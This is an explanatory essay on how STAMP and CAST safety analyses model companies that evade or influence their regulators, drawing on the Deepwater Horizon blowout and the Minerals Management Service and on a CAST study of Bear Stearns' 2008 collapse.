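# How STAMP accident analyses represent companies that evade or influence their regulators

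## How STAMP places a regulator above a company

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a model of how accidents happen. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set it out at book length in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). In older models, an accident is a chain of events that usually starts when a part breaks. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A system stays safe while somebody or something keeps its behaviour within limits, which she calls safety constraints. An accident means that this control was inadequate, even if every part worked as its designers intended.

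Controllers in this sense include thermostats, pilots, company boards and government agencies. Analysts who use STAMP draw them all in one diagram, the control structure, with the regulator above the company and the company above its plant. Commands run down the diagram and information runs up. The diagram shows well how regulation ought to work, but companies have goals of their own. Their managers learn when inspectors come, choose what to report and pay people to get the rules changed. It is not obvious that a diagram of commands and reports can represent such conduct.

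STAMP is only a set of assumptions about accidents, as the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains. Engineers apply it through two methods, using STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for hazards before anything goes wrong and CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) to work out why an accident happened.

### The control loop

A thermostat that heats a room has all the parts of a control loop. The thermostat is the controller and the room is the controlled process. The thermostat acts on the room through an actuator, the heating element, and measures its temperature through a sensor, the thermometer. It also needs a process model, which is a record of the state of the thing it controls. This model contains only the current temperature, the target temperature and perhaps a few rules about how temperature changes. When the recorded temperature is below the target,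 the thermostat switches the heating element on. Readings from the thermometer update the model, and the thermostat switches the element off when the recorded temperature reaches the target.

A controller needs a goal, a means of acting, a means of observing and a model of the process it controls. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson traces most accidents of interaction, which can happen without any part breaking, to a model that no longer matches the process. The mismatch often starts with a wrong reading. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979, an indicator showed that a valve had moved when it had not, because the designers had wired the indicator to the valve's power instead of its position. Regulators nearly always rely on a proxy too, such as a company's emissions log instead of the emissions themselves.

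Analysts describe a human controller as having a mental model. Leveson and Thomas allow this model to include beliefs about "other relevant aspects of the system or the environment" besides the process itself. This matters when the controller is a company manager, who has beliefs about the inspector as well as the plant. The manager may act on a forecast of what the inspector will do next, whereas the temperature of a heated room does not depend on any forecast of what the thermostat will do.

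### From the legislature to the plant

Engineers describe a larger system by stacking these loops in a diagram, where a higher position means more authority. Each controller directs what is immediately below it and takes direction from what is immediately above it. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, pilots send commands to an airliner's automation, which sends commands to the aircraft's physical systems, so the automation is both a controller and a controlled process.

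A company occupies the same double position. Picture a chemical company whose plant has a scrubber, a device that strips toxic gas from the exhaust. The managers control the plant through budgets, staffing and operating procedures, and they get back maintenance reports and gas readings. From the regulator the company receives emission limits, permits and fines, and it sends up reports of its own. For the managers, the plant is the controlled process. For the regulator, the company is. (The thing at the bottom need not even be physical: Spencer (2012), in *Engineering Financial Safety*, put the balance sheet of the investment bank Bear Stearns there.)

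Regulators have controllers too. *Applying System Engineering to Pharmaceutical Safety*, by Leveson, Couturier and colleagues, describes how the United States Congress partly controls the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through its budget and oversight, while the FDA controls the approval of the drugs that companies develop. The paper distinguishes control channels, through which one group affects another's behaviour, from information channels, which carry feedback.

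Feedback becomes less detailed at higher levels of the control structure. In an example from *Engineering a Safer World*, the manager of an oil refinery needs to know how well staff maintain the safety equipment and how far they follow the safety requirements, while the chief executive of the parent company has a broader and much less detailed view. A regulator is one level higher, outside the company, and depends on the company for much of what it learns. Rules also become more general at higher levels. A government standard may require a hazard analysis, while the company's designers control how they carry it out and which specific constraints result. Leveson regards this division of labour as normal. She would rather have managers take responsibility for safety than have government impose it, since managers directly control design and operations, but she says government has to step in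 where companies are "unwilling or incapable". STAMP therefore allows for unwilling companies, but its diagrams show them with the same boxes and arrows as willing ones.

Leveson's general diagram of a regulated American industry, in the same book, shows two hierarchies side by side, one for developing a product and one for operating it. Congress and the state legislatures are at the top of both. A single box below them contains government agencies, industry associations, user associations, unions, insurance companies and courts. Below that are company management, then the managers of projects or operations, and, on the operating side, the human and automated controllers of the physical process. The legislatures send legislation down to the second level, which sends regulations, standards, certification, legal penalties and case law down to companies. Companies send up certification information,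 change reports and accident reports, and the diagram lists whistleblowers alongside these. The inputs to the legislatures are government reports, hearings and open meetings, accidents, and lobbying.

Leveson's general model includes lobbying as feedback, in the same list as accidents, which suggests that its function is to tell legislators how well their laws are working. Some of it does, but lobbying is also an attempt to change the laws legislators make. Leveson also puts industry associations in the same box as regulators, as controllers of companies, although the associations' members are companies.

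Leveson and Thomas give some reason not to draw lobbying as control. They write that influencing another component does not amount to control, which involves purposeful decisions, usually supervision, and a close tie to authority. A pilot who declares an emergency can make air traffic controllers respond but has no authority over them. A lobbyist has a purpose but no authority over Congress, so lobbying passes one part of their test and fails another. They also reassure beginners that a wrong label seldom does much harm. An analyst who has marked a command as feedback will still ask what happens when that feedback is missing or late, and so reach the same scenario. This reasoning works for an alarm signal but less well for lobbying, where the danger comes from a message that arrives on time and succeeds.

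The arrows in a STAMP control structure do not guarantee that anyone follows orders. A downward arrow means only that a mechanism exists for giving an instruction, and an upward arrow means that one exists for reporting. The recipient may ignore the instruction, and the report may be inaccurate or never come. The *STPA Handbook* explains this under the heading "A control structure does not assume obedience", so STAMP does not take companies to be compliant. However, the examples that Leveson and Thomas give of problems between pilots and air traffic control are innocent: a radio that does not work, a mistaken instruction, and a pilot who departs from an instruction in order to keep the flight safe. The same arrows would represent a pilot who disobeys for profit and hides it, but the analyst would have to think of that case unprompted.

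### What a CAST analyst writes down

In 2006 a Comair airliner crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, after its crew tried to take off from the wrong runway. Lecture notes on CAST from MIT OpenCourseWare use an analysis of the crash by Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, to introduce the method's first steps. The analyst names the hazard, which here includes operations on wrong runways or taxiways, and turns it into a constraint that the control structure must prevent them. To find out why it did not, the analyst chooses which components to include, starting from the physical process and asking which inadequate controls allowed the events there. Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory*, a summary of Leveson's handbook on the method, lists the later steps as examining each controller, looking for flaws in the control structure as a whole, and making recommendations.

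The analyst makes four entries for each controller. Its responsibilities are the safety constraints it had to enforce. Its context consists of the pressures and circumstances under which it made decisions. Its unsafe control actions are what it did, or failed to do, that led to the hazard. Its process model flaws are its mistaken beliefs.

STPA uses the same notion of an unsafe control action, and Leveson and Thomas sort such actions into four types that they describe as provably complete. A controller may fail to give a command that safety requires, as when a regulator does not order a repair. It may give a command that causes a hazard, such as approval of a dangerous design. It may give a sound command too early, too late or out of order. Or it may stop too soon or carry on too long, as an agency does when it ends a programme of inspections before the problem has gone. (In STPA the word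 "context" means something narrower than in CAST, namely the conditions that make a command unsafe. Braking is fine on landing and dangerous during take-off.)

Most of the explanation in a CAST analysis is in the context entry. A 2024 report by Polly Harrington and colleagues, listed in MIT's catalogue of STAMP work, describes the aim as finding out why actions that proved unsafe seemed reasonable at the time, without blaming individuals. Avoiding blame has drawbacks as well as benefits when the act was deliberate. The catalogue also shows that analysts apply the method to companies and regulators together. Clementino Veras Neto, Rodrigo Rose and John Thomas (2025) studied the Sikorsky S92A, a helicopter that is not certified to land on raised offshore platforms but flies mainly in the offshore market under exemptions from the Federal Aviation Administration. They analysed a hypothetical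 accident, closely based on a real incident, and found unsafe decisions by flight crews, operators, the manufacturer and the agency.

For the imaginary chemical company, after a gas leak, an analyst might fill in the entries like this.

| Entry | The regulator | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Set emission limits, inspect plants, punish breaches | Keep the scrubber running, report emissions accurately |
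| Context | Two inspectors for forty plants after a budget cut | Falling prices; the scrubber is expensive to run |
| Unsafe control actions | Does not order the company to run the scrubber | Switches the scrubber off between inspections |
| Process model flaws | Inspectors believe that the scrubber always runs | Managers believe that a short leak cannot reach the town |

The table doesn't show that the managers know when the inspectors will come, though the whole scheme depends on this. Their knowledge doesn't fit naturally in the entry for beliefs, because that entry is for flawed beliefs and this one is correct.

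### Drift and strategy

STAMP takes its account of how organisations become dangerous from the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. He argued in 1997 that competition and pressure to cut costs gradually move an organisation's behaviour towards the boundary of what is safe, and that major accidents seldom come from independent failures coinciding. Each step is sensible by local standards. For example, a crew postpones a repair, nothing happens, and the longer interval becomes normal. No single person can see how the savings in one department combine with those in another. The 1984 gas leak at the Bhopal pesticide plant in India is a standard example. The plant had a refrigeration unit, a vent scrubber, a flare tower and alarms, which together failed to stop the release.

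Drift of this kind can happen without anyone thinking about the regulator. A strategic firm chooses its conduct by predicting how its regulator will observe and respond. The chemical company is drifting if its maintenance crew lets the scrubber decay because the money always goes elsewhere, but it is acting strategically if its managers switch the scrubber off the day after the inspector leaves. A change to unannounced inspections would distinguish the two cases. It would force the managers to change their plan at once. It might also expose the decayed scrubber, but it would not remove a reason for the neglect, which never depended on when inspectors came.

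Drift and strategy need different remedies. A drifting company may lack good information about how close it is to the boundary, which better gauges and audits can provide. A strategic company may already have that information and be withholding it, so the regulator needs a measurement that the company does not control. In practice the two overlap. Cost pressure motivates both, and drift becomes strategy when somebody notices the decayed scrubber and decides not to mention it. Rasmussen's account also allows for strategy. He described adaptation as a search for cheaper ways of working, and a company searching for them will find gaps in enforcement as readily as slack in a maintenance schedule. But his account works equally well when nobody intends anything, so an analyst who uses it by habit can miss an intention that was there.

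### Evasion, capture and where to record them

Evasion is conduct by which a company escapes a rule's purpose without changing the rule. The chemical company might break the rule by running the plant with the scrubber off, conceal the breach by altering the log, or use a loophole, perhaps by splitting the plant on paper into two units, each too small for the rule to cover. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence steers regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, by changing either the rule or how vigorously officials apply it.

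Capture does not require a bribe. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote a columnist's description of agencies that "come to identify with the regulated industry" and protect its interests against the public's. Their main concern, though, is that people diagnose capture far too easily. One of their examples is a letter of 1892 in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and soon afterwards attorney general of the United States, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. The older such a commission got, Olney wrote, the more it would incline to "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads had captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only that an interested party predicted as much. (It is rather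 good evidence of strategy, since Olney was advising a company what to do on the strength of a forecast about its regulator.)

Another of their examples concerns limits on cotton dust in American workplaces. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large firms, having paid to comply, no longer wanted the rules changed, and he inferred that the cost of compliance now protected them from new competitors. Carpenter and Moss answer that rules can also stay the same because of inertia, political institutions that make any change difficult, or public support. A friendly relationship followed by a lenient decision therefore makes capture plausible but doesn't prove it. An analyst who writes "capture" in an accident report needs evidence that the industry exerted influence and that this influence changed what the regulator did in a way that harmed the public.

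STAMP does not specify where an analyst should record evasion or capture. The analyst can choose from at least six places, and one episode may belong in several. The choice affects the recommendations, since an analyst who records an overstretched inspectorate is likely to recommend a bigger budget, while one who records a forged log is likely to recommend independent measurement.

1. The regulator's context. Here the analyst lists budget cuts, political pressure or inspectors' hopes of a job in the industry among the circumstances in which officials made their decisions. This can explain leniency without a charge of corruption. The risk is that the company's own efforts shrink to a background condition, like bad weather.

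2. The company's process model. Managers' beliefs about the regulator can stand beside their beliefs about the plant: when inspectors come, what they measure, how large a fine would be. This entry can hold the forecast itself, which is what makes a firm strategic. To use it the analyst has to record beliefs that were true as well as those that were false.

3. The company's unsafe control actions. An order to switch off the scrubber fits easily, because it is a command to the plant that leads to a hazard. An attempt to mislead the inspector fits badly. In the usual drawing a company has control actions only over what lies below it, and whatever it sends upwards counts as feedback.

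4. Distorted feedback. A false emissions log is a defect in the upward channel, and the classification of control flaws in *Engineering a Safer World* has categories ready for it, among them measurement inaccuracies and incorrect or missing information. A forged log and a broken gauge fall under the same headings, so the analyst must add who altered the figures and why.

5. An added line of influence. The analyst can draw an arrow that the official chart of authority lacks, say from the company to the legislature or from a trade association to the head of the agency. Leveson and Thomas permit arrows for communication that is neither control nor feedback. Such a line records that a channel existed. Its label has to carry the rest: what passed along it, and whether any decision changed as a result.

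6. A loop that changes over time. Control structures always change, Leveson writes, particularly those that contain people and organisations. An agency may lose staff, narrow its rules or hand its testing over to the companies, and each step may take years. A single diagram captures only the end state, so the analyst needs diagrams from two dates or a dynamic model, which Leveson and colleagues pair with their static one. Even then the model can show that oversight weakened without showing whether anyone set out to weaken it.

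## Deepwater Horizon: BP and the Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), an agency of the Department of the Interior, regulated American offshore drilling from 1982 to 2010. Its oversight fell behind the industry over that period, and scholars still disagree about why. Among other rigs, MMS oversaw the Deepwater Horizon, which was working for BP on the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico.

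On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon rig lost control of a well. According to the *Macondo Investigation Report Executive Summary* (2016) by the Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, the rig was about fifty miles off Louisiana and the crew was closing the well for temporary abandonment. Oil and gas rose to the rig and caught fire. The explosions and fire killed eleven people and injured seventeen, and the well leaked for 87 days.

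*STAMP Analysis of Deepwater Blowout Accident* (Pereira, Morgado and colleagues, 2015) takes its sequence of events from BP's own investigation. The day before the explosion, workers pumped a light cement foam into the well to keep oil and gas out, and the cement probably failed. The crew then ran a negative pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether anything leaks in. The readings did not agree, but the crew attributed the difference to a "bladder effect" and accepted the test. Oil and gas flowed in unnoticed. When the crew responded, they sent the flow to a separator on the rig instead of over the side, which released gas around them. The blowout preventer, a device at the wellhead that should seal the well in an emergency, also failed.

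### The regulator's position

The MMS leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their rents and royalties, and regulated the safety of their drilling. By 2010 it was bringing in about $13 billion a year, according to *Case Study*, a University of Vermont teaching case on the agency (Mulligan, 2011).

The Minerals Management Service had few inspectors in the Gulf of Mexico, where most of the drilling was. The National Academies' *Regulatory Reform* (2012) gives a ratio of about one inspector to 54 facilities there, compared with one to five in the Pacific. In a survey that Mulligan cites, nearly half the inspectors felt they lacked the training for their job. Some said they relied on company representatives to explain new technology, so the companies were supplying part of the regulator's process model. In the New Orleans district, a single drilling engineer reviewed several hundred permit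 applications a year.

Waters more than 1,000 feet deep supplied 4.4 per cent of the Gulf's oil when the MMS began and the great majority by 2010. The agency's drilling rules were the same at every depth and left critical steps to the companies. No official had to review the negative pressure test before work continued at Macondo, and the National Academies think such a review might have exposed the leak.

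The agency turned to the industry for some of its standards. In 1991 it began discussing with oil companies whether each should have a formal system for managing safety offshore. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, produced a recommended practice, RP 75. It became compulsory only in 2010, after the agency's break-up (Carrigan, 2012, *Structured to Fail?*). Until then a company could ignore RP 75 without breaking any rule, so an analyst who looked only for violations would not have recorded that it had done so.

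The Interior Department's inspector general documented close ties between some staff and the companies, in two sets of findings that Carrigan summarises. The 2008 findings concern a programme that collected royalties in oil and gas instead of money and did not regulate drilling. Nine employees had accepted meals, parties or trips from the industry, and two admitted to sexual relationships with industry contacts. The May 2010 findings concern the Lake Charles office in Louisiana, which regulated drilling. Its staff had accepted lunches, tickets to sporting events, and hunting and fishing trips. "Obviously, we're all oil industry," the district manager said, explaining that most of his inspectors had once worked on the platforms they now inspected.

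Some of the conduct Mulligan reports is closer to evasion. A few inspectors allegedly let drilling companies fill in the inspection checklist in pencil and then traced over it in pen, and investigators found a small number of forms that appeared to have been filled in this way. Another inspector had recorded breaches at a company in earlier visits, but recorded none in the four inspections he made while negotiating for a job there. Inspectors also often warned companies before visiting. Mulligan cautions that it is unclear whether companies got anything in return for their gifts, and that the advance warnings may have followed an office policy.

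The pencilled checklists are the most interesting of these episodes for a control analyst, because an inspection is meant to give the regulator a measurement that the company does not control, and here the company was writing it down. But there is little evidence that this happened often, and the gifts at Lake Charles stopped in 2007, three years before the blowout. These episodes are better evidence that the agency was open to influence than that influence caused the accident.

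### The CAST analysis

Pereira and colleagues define the hazard as the unintended entry of oil and gas into the well, and the safety constraint as preventing it. They draw the control structure as its designers meant it to work. Congress is at the top, followed by the MMS and then the "concessionary", BP, which held the lease. BP directs Transocean, which owned the rig, and Halliburton, which supplied the cementing. Below them are the drilling crew, the computerised systems and the well. The MMS oversees BP through regulations, permits, fines and surveillance, and receives accident reports, operational reports, notices of change and complaints in return.

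The feedback to Congress consists of government reports, "Lobbies", hearings and open meetings, and accident reports. This list is almost identical to the one in Leveson's general diagram of a regulated industry. However, the level below Congress in her diagram includes industry associations, which lobby. Pereira and colleagues have only the MMS at that level, so their diagram does not clearly show where the lobbying comes from. They do not discuss who lobbied, what the lobbyists wanted or whether any law changed as a result. Their table of controllers, where such questions might have come up, has no row for Congress.

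The table covers four controllers. In shortened form, its entries are these:

| Controller | Inadequate control actions | Context | Process or mental model flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driller and mudlogger (who monitors the drilling fluid) | Misread the sensors; sent the flow to the separator | Shift change, delays, cost pressure, no formal procedure for interpreting tests | Thought a "bladder effect" explained the pressure readings |
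| Platform management | Provided no such procedure; released the cementing team without integrity tests | Shift change, delays, cost pressure | The same belief, and a belief that Halliburton's cement tests were unnecessary |
| BP | Failed to meet MMS regulations; had no standards for integrity tests | Delays, cost pressure | "Anti-regulatory culture" |
| MMS | Had no rules specific to deep water; accepted blowout preventer tests that did not match the conditions of use | No pressures or circumstances | Empty |

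The MMS row in the published table appears to be misaligned. The agency's name occurs twice, and the other entries seem to have shifted one column to the right, which would put its duties under control actions and its failures under context. The row contains only duties and failures. It omits what officials believed and the pressures on them, such as their budget, a shortage of inspectors, friendships with the companies, and demand from Washington for more oil. The table helps explain why the drillers' decisions seemed reasonable at the time, but not why the regulator's did.

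BP's last entry in the table, "anti-regulatory culture", is also odd because it describes an attitude towards the MMS, not a belief that could be true or false. The "bladder effect" was a mistaken belief about the well, which further tests could have disproved. Pereira and colleagues give no evidence for the culture and don't mention it outside the table. They had good reason to include something about BP's view of its regulator, because such views plainly affect how a company behaves, but a more specific entry would be more useful. It could state whether BP's managers expected inspectors to notice a breach, and whether they thought a fine would cost less than another day on the well. That would show whether BP was acting strategically, whereas a "culture" is compatible with strategy, drift or plain dislike of paperwork.

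The table does record the simplest form of evasion, BP's failure to meet federal regulations, but it doesn't name the regulations. The National Academies provide outside support, noting that the agency's successor, which investigated the blowout, found evidence that companies drilling the well had broken rules then in force.

Pereira and colleagues mainly conclude that safety controls adapted more slowly than the industry, which was moving into deeper water to produce more. They call this an "asynchronous evolution". For example, the MMS did not tighten its requirements for blowout preventers as drilling changed, so companies may have used preventers unsuited to deep water. They add that weak enforcement at the top tends to be repeated further down, as each level fails to hold the next one to its limits. Many of the decisions that contributed to the accident were acceptable when viewed one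 at a time.

This is Rasmussen's drift, applied to a regulator and an industry together. The National Academies describe a mechanism that fits it. The MMS relied mainly on prescriptive rules, which specify equipment and procedures in detail. Such rules take years to write and usually respond to past events, so they lag behind new technology even when everyone acts in good faith. The agency's funding and technical staff also stayed level or shrank while drilling increased. All of this could have happened without anyone resisting better rules, and Pereira and colleagues do not examine whether anyone did.

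### Leveson's testimony and Boebert's bystander

Leveson had already drawn a control structure for the Macondo well in *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* (2011), her testimony to a Senate committee. She defined the hazard as methane surging uncontrolled up the well. In her structure, the MMS approved plans and issued drilling permits, and by using these powers properly it could, "at least theoretically", have controlled part of the safety of operations. She did not explain why it had failed to do so.

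Her testimony does describe how an industry can hold back a rule. Blowout preventers became less effective as drilling moved into deeper water. According to Leveson, the industry ignored many earlier failures and insisted that nobody could improve the design, yet an improved preventer appeared soon after the blowout. She compares this with American refrigerators in the 1950s, which could trap and suffocate children who played inside them. Manufacturers said they could not afford safer latches. When the law forced them to change, they switched to magnetic latches, which were cheaper and more reliable.

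In both cases the companies gave the government incorrect information about what was feasible, and the error favoured leaving things as they were. In a STAMP diagram this information is feedback, but it concerns the rule rather than the state of the plant. Some of the delay that Pereira and colleagues describe may therefore have come from companies arguing for it. Leveson does not say whether the companies believed their own claim, so an analyst cannot tell whether it was strategic or an honest mistake.

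Most of Leveson's remedies provide better information or better incentives. She warns that managers often judge the safety of a whole system by counting injuries to individual workers. The Deepwater Horizon had gone more than seven years without an accident that caused a worker to miss work. She doubts that the API should lead the writing of standards and prefers the American aviation model, in which an independent non-profit body leads this work.

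Leveson also suggests a scheme used in aviation, where the regulator delegates some approvals to designated engineering representatives, experts who may be employees of the company they are checking. She mentions that the scheme includes safeguards against conflicts of interest. It would relieve an agency with one inspector for every 54 facilities, but it would need more care with a company that tries to evade or influence its regulator, because that company would employ some of the people checking it.

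Earl Boebert, a retired scientist from Sandia National Laboratories, and James Blossom spent five years on a book about the accident, *Deepwater Horizon: A Systems Study of the Macondo Disaster* (2016). They used the principles of Leveson's model but did not adopt it in full because, as Boebert explains in *Avoiding catastrophe*, there were almost no recordings of event data and key people refused to testify. Both gaps matter for the study of evasion. CAST depends on knowing what controllers believed, and people who may face prosecution or a lawsuit have good reason not to disclose this. An honest analyst then has to leave parts of the analysis blank or use a cover term such as "culture".

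BP wrote its own report on the accident using a barrier model, which treats an accident as something that passes through holes in a series of defences. Boebert says the report listed eight failed barriers, each the responsibility of somebody other than BP. Pereira and colleagues take their eight-step sequence of events from this report. They disagree with its verdict and, in their table, blame BP for breaking regulations and lacking standards. But their evidence about the physical events comes from the party with the most to lose, and an analyst would normally want to check it against another source.

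Boebert and Blossom's own hierarchy has BP's corporate management at the top, followed by the company's exploration and production office in Houston, which people on the rig called "Town", then the rig and the well. The regulator "acted essentially as a bystander". Boebert writes that corporate managers ran BP more like a hedge fund than an engineering firm, imposing severe cost limits and leaving the units to work out how to meet them. Town had too few staff to handle a difficult well and sent the rig confused instructions.

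"Bystander" describes the MMS fairly in the final hours, when no official had to approve anything, but less fairly in the preceding months. The agency had granted approvals for the well, and Boebert himself says that Town was under pressure to leave Macondo in time to meet an important regulatory deadline. A regulator that issues permits and sets deadlines is still part of the control structure, and its inaction would also count as an unsafe control action. An analyst who moves the regulator to the side of the diagram no longer has to explain how it became a bystander.

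### Did conflicting missions cause the failure?

The usual explanation is that the agency's missions conflicted, because an agency that earns money from drilling has a reason not to obstruct it. Ken Salazar, then Secretary of the Interior, gave this conflict as his reason for breaking up the MMS in May 2010. The fourth volume of the Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) also treats safety and revenue as conflicting. It cites the creation of regulators for American mines, American nuclear power and British offshore drilling as precedents for separating safety from resource development.

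Carrigan compared this explanation with the agency's history and found that the part about revenue fits badly. The MMS kept its revenue and offshore divisions far apart. In 2008, about 69 per cent of its engineering and investigation staff worked in Louisiana and 5 per cent in Colorado, compared with under 1 per cent and 56 per cent of its accounting and budget staff. The divisions' computer systems were not fully linked. When a company corrected its production figures, the offshore division did not pass the correction on to the people who checked royalties, which made revenue harder to collect. An offshore inspector in Louisiana was therefore unlikely to be thinking about revenue targets.

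The agency's revenue side did not do well, as one would expect it to have done if the agency had sacrificed safety for revenue. Between 1986 and 2009, congressional auditors wrote 34 reports mainly about revenue collection and seven mainly about the offshore division. Congress responded by giving the revenue division more money. The offshore division's budget fell by 38 per cent in real terms over the fifteen years to 1997, and the part that paid for regulation fell by 24 per cent.

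Critics also pointed out that Congress let the MMS keep some of the rent from its leases, which seemed to reward it for being lenient. Carrigan shows that the arrangement instead gave the agency a reason to refuse permits. The MMS kept rent only from leases that were not yet producing oil or gas, and approving a well would bring a lease closer to production and so end the rent. In any case, Congress fixed the amount in advance.

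This evidence is strong for inspectors but weaker for senior officials. Mulligan reports that every MMS director for at least fifteen years had admitted that revenue dominated their attention. Chris Oynes, who ran the Gulf office, presided over an auction that raised $824 million in 1997 and received a presidential award for distinguished service the following year. He recalled that staff would tell each other, "Headquarters isn't paying attention." Carrigan argues that most of the evidence critics rely on concerns people other than senior officials, though he does not rule out that those officials neglected safety for revenue.

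Carrigan compared 144 federal agencies and found that regulators with other duties met their goals less often. Staff in these agencies were less sure how their work related to the agency's goals, but this uncertainty accounted for only about 14 per cent of the gap. The difficulty of coordinating related tasks may explain some of the rest. But before 1982, two separate agencies managed offshore leasing and operations, which led to delay, duplication and neglect. In his later book, Carrigan (2017) maintains that combining such missions can still be better than separating them.

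Carrigan takes the conflict inside the offshore division more seriously, because the division both promoted drilling and regulated it. The same staff had to cooperate on both tasks, so separating the tasks could not protect one from the other. From the mid-1990s, presidents, Congress and the public increasingly wanted more domestic oil. Carrigan largely attributes the agency's cooperative style, and its alleged habit of playing down its own scientists' warnings, to this pressure. He does not claim that the MMS regulated well. Oil spills were at historically low levels until 2010, but in an industry where disasters are rare and enormous, a good record may only mean that one has not happened yet.

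If Carrigan is right, the important influence on the MMS came from above, through budgets and presidential directives. In Pereira and colleagues' diagram, Congress sends down only "legislation", so the model has no channel for this influence. Its effects would belong in the context entry for the MMS, which is empty. Carrigan's account also makes capture harder to diagnose. An agency that favours drilling because elected politicians want oil is obeying its controllers. It is captured only if the industry led the politicians to want it. "Lobbies" raises this question, but Pereira and colleagues do not address it.

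### Offshore oversight since 2010

Under Salazar's order, three bodies replaced the Minerals Management Service. A revenue office began work in October 2010. A year later, the department split the remaining functions between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handles leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which handles safety.

In October 2010 the government also made RP 75 compulsory, through a regulation that requires each operator to have a safety and environmental management system. A later rule on well control requires, among other things, that a blowout preventer's shear rams, which cut through the drill pipe, be able to seal the well in a blowout. This rule sets a testable result for a particular piece of equipment, whereas the 2010 regulation requires companies to follow a process for finding and managing their own risks.

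The National Academies' *Incentives of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry Regulatory Structure* (2023) examines what these rules encourage companies to do. Detailed rules are easy to inspect, but they encourage companies and regulators to treat compliance as if it were safety. A management system suits an industry whose risks vary from well to well, but it works as intended only if the company wants it to. Unlike North Sea regulators, American regulators do not review the documents before a company starts using them. A poor system may therefore come to light only after a major failure or in an audit, and audits take place every three years, so a strategic firm can predict them.

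Liability is harder to escape by such means, because it depends on the outcome. Offshore operators must pay the whole cost of cleaning up a spill, although the law capped their liability for damages at about $133 million as of 2015. BP puts its total bill for Macondo at $67 billion, including criminal and civil penalties. The threat of such a bill gives companies a reason to prevent blowouts whether or not they expect an inspection, but only to the extent that their managers believe a blowout could happen to them.

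In its 2016 volume, the Chemical Safety Board judged the new system inadequate because the management rule set no goal for how far a company must reduce risk, and BSEE's own audits suggested that a "culture of minimal regulatory compliance" persisted in the Gulf. The first complaint is now weaker, because the general duties that the National Academies list in 2023 include using recognised engineering practices that reduce risks to the lowest practicable level. BSEE still relies on outside standards, however, and its regulations incorporate more than 125 from bodies including the API.

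In 2026 the Interior Department undid part of the reorganisation by merging the two offshore bureaus. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that Democrats and environmentalists say this reverses key reforms made after the disaster. Days earlier, senior lawmakers had warned that the merger could weaken federal oversight (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). The merger puts the promotion and regulation of drilling back together. Carrigan thought the conflict between these two tasks was real, but he also thought they needed close coordination.

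In his view, much will depend on what politicians ask of the merged agency. In August 2026 the Department of the Interior proposed changes to the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, which it said would advance "American Energy Dominance" while keeping strong safety and environmental oversight. *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements* (Anchondo, 2026) describes the proposal as the Trump administration's second attempt to roll back safety requirements there.

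## Bear Stearns and the 2008 financial crisis

Melissa Spencer's CAST analysis of the investment bank Bear Stearns fills in the regulators' context, which Pereira and colleagues left empty for the MMS. She listed the banks' search for loopholes, their political power and the salaries they could pay. She therefore captured more of the companies' strategy than the offshore analysts did, but she recorded it as a condition the regulators faced rather than as actions by the banks.

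Spencer wrote the analysis as a master's thesis under Leveson's supervision. It covers the collapse of Bear Stearns in March 2008 and treats the wider crisis, which grew out of falling American house prices and became a panic that September, only as background. She chose Bear after reading that its former executives had compared the collapse to "an act of God" when they spoke to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a panel that Congress created in 2009 to find the causes of the crisis. Spencer objected that people had created and operated the whole system, so the collapse could be analysed as an engineering accident.

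Bear Stearns was the smallest of the five large American investment banks. It had no insured deposits and relied heavily on repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a bank sells a security for cash and promises to buy it back, usually the next day, so the sale is in effect a short loan with the security as collateral. In Spencer's example, the borrower hands over a security worth $100 and receives $98. Repos are a cheap way to borrow and fairly safe for the lender, but the borrower has to raise the money again every day.

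### The balance sheet as the controlled process

With no physical process to start from, Spencer chose the bank's balance sheet because it obeys a fixed equation:

Assets = Liabilities + Equity

A bank's assets (what it owns) equal its liabilities (what it owes) plus its equity (what would remain for the shareholders). This equation holds whether or not the bank is solvent. If a bank owns $90 and owes $100, its equity is minus $10 and the two sides are still equal. Spencer writes that a solvent bank satisfies the equation and uses the balance as a stand-in for physical soundness, but the balance doesn't distinguish a solvent bank from an insolvent one. A controller has to keep equity above zero and make sure the bank could turn enough of its assets into cash within a week. Spencer's four hazards do cover both requirements.

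| Hazard | Safety constraint |
|---|---|
| The bank cannot pay its debts, because its assets are hard to sell | The bank must be able to pay debts as they fall due |
| The bank owes more than it owns | The bank must always have a solvent balance sheet |
| The market cannot tell what a financial instrument is worth | Market participants must be able to value instruments |
| The market cannot tell whether the bank is creditworthy | Market participants must be able to judge the bank's creditworthiness |

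A homeowner who misses a mortgage payment but lives in a valuable house is illiquid. Homeowners who owe more on the mortgage than the house is worth are insolvent, even if they make every payment on time.

Spencer found these constraints harder to write than those for aircraft. Everybody agrees that aircraft should keep apart, but a bank that could repay all its debts at every moment could hardly make a profit. To keep politics out of the analysis, she left profit-seeking alone and assumed that a market can regulate itself unless something, such as unequal information, gets in the way. Yet one of the mistaken beliefs she attributes to the regulators, that financial institutions would "self-regulate", is uncomfortably close to her own assumption.

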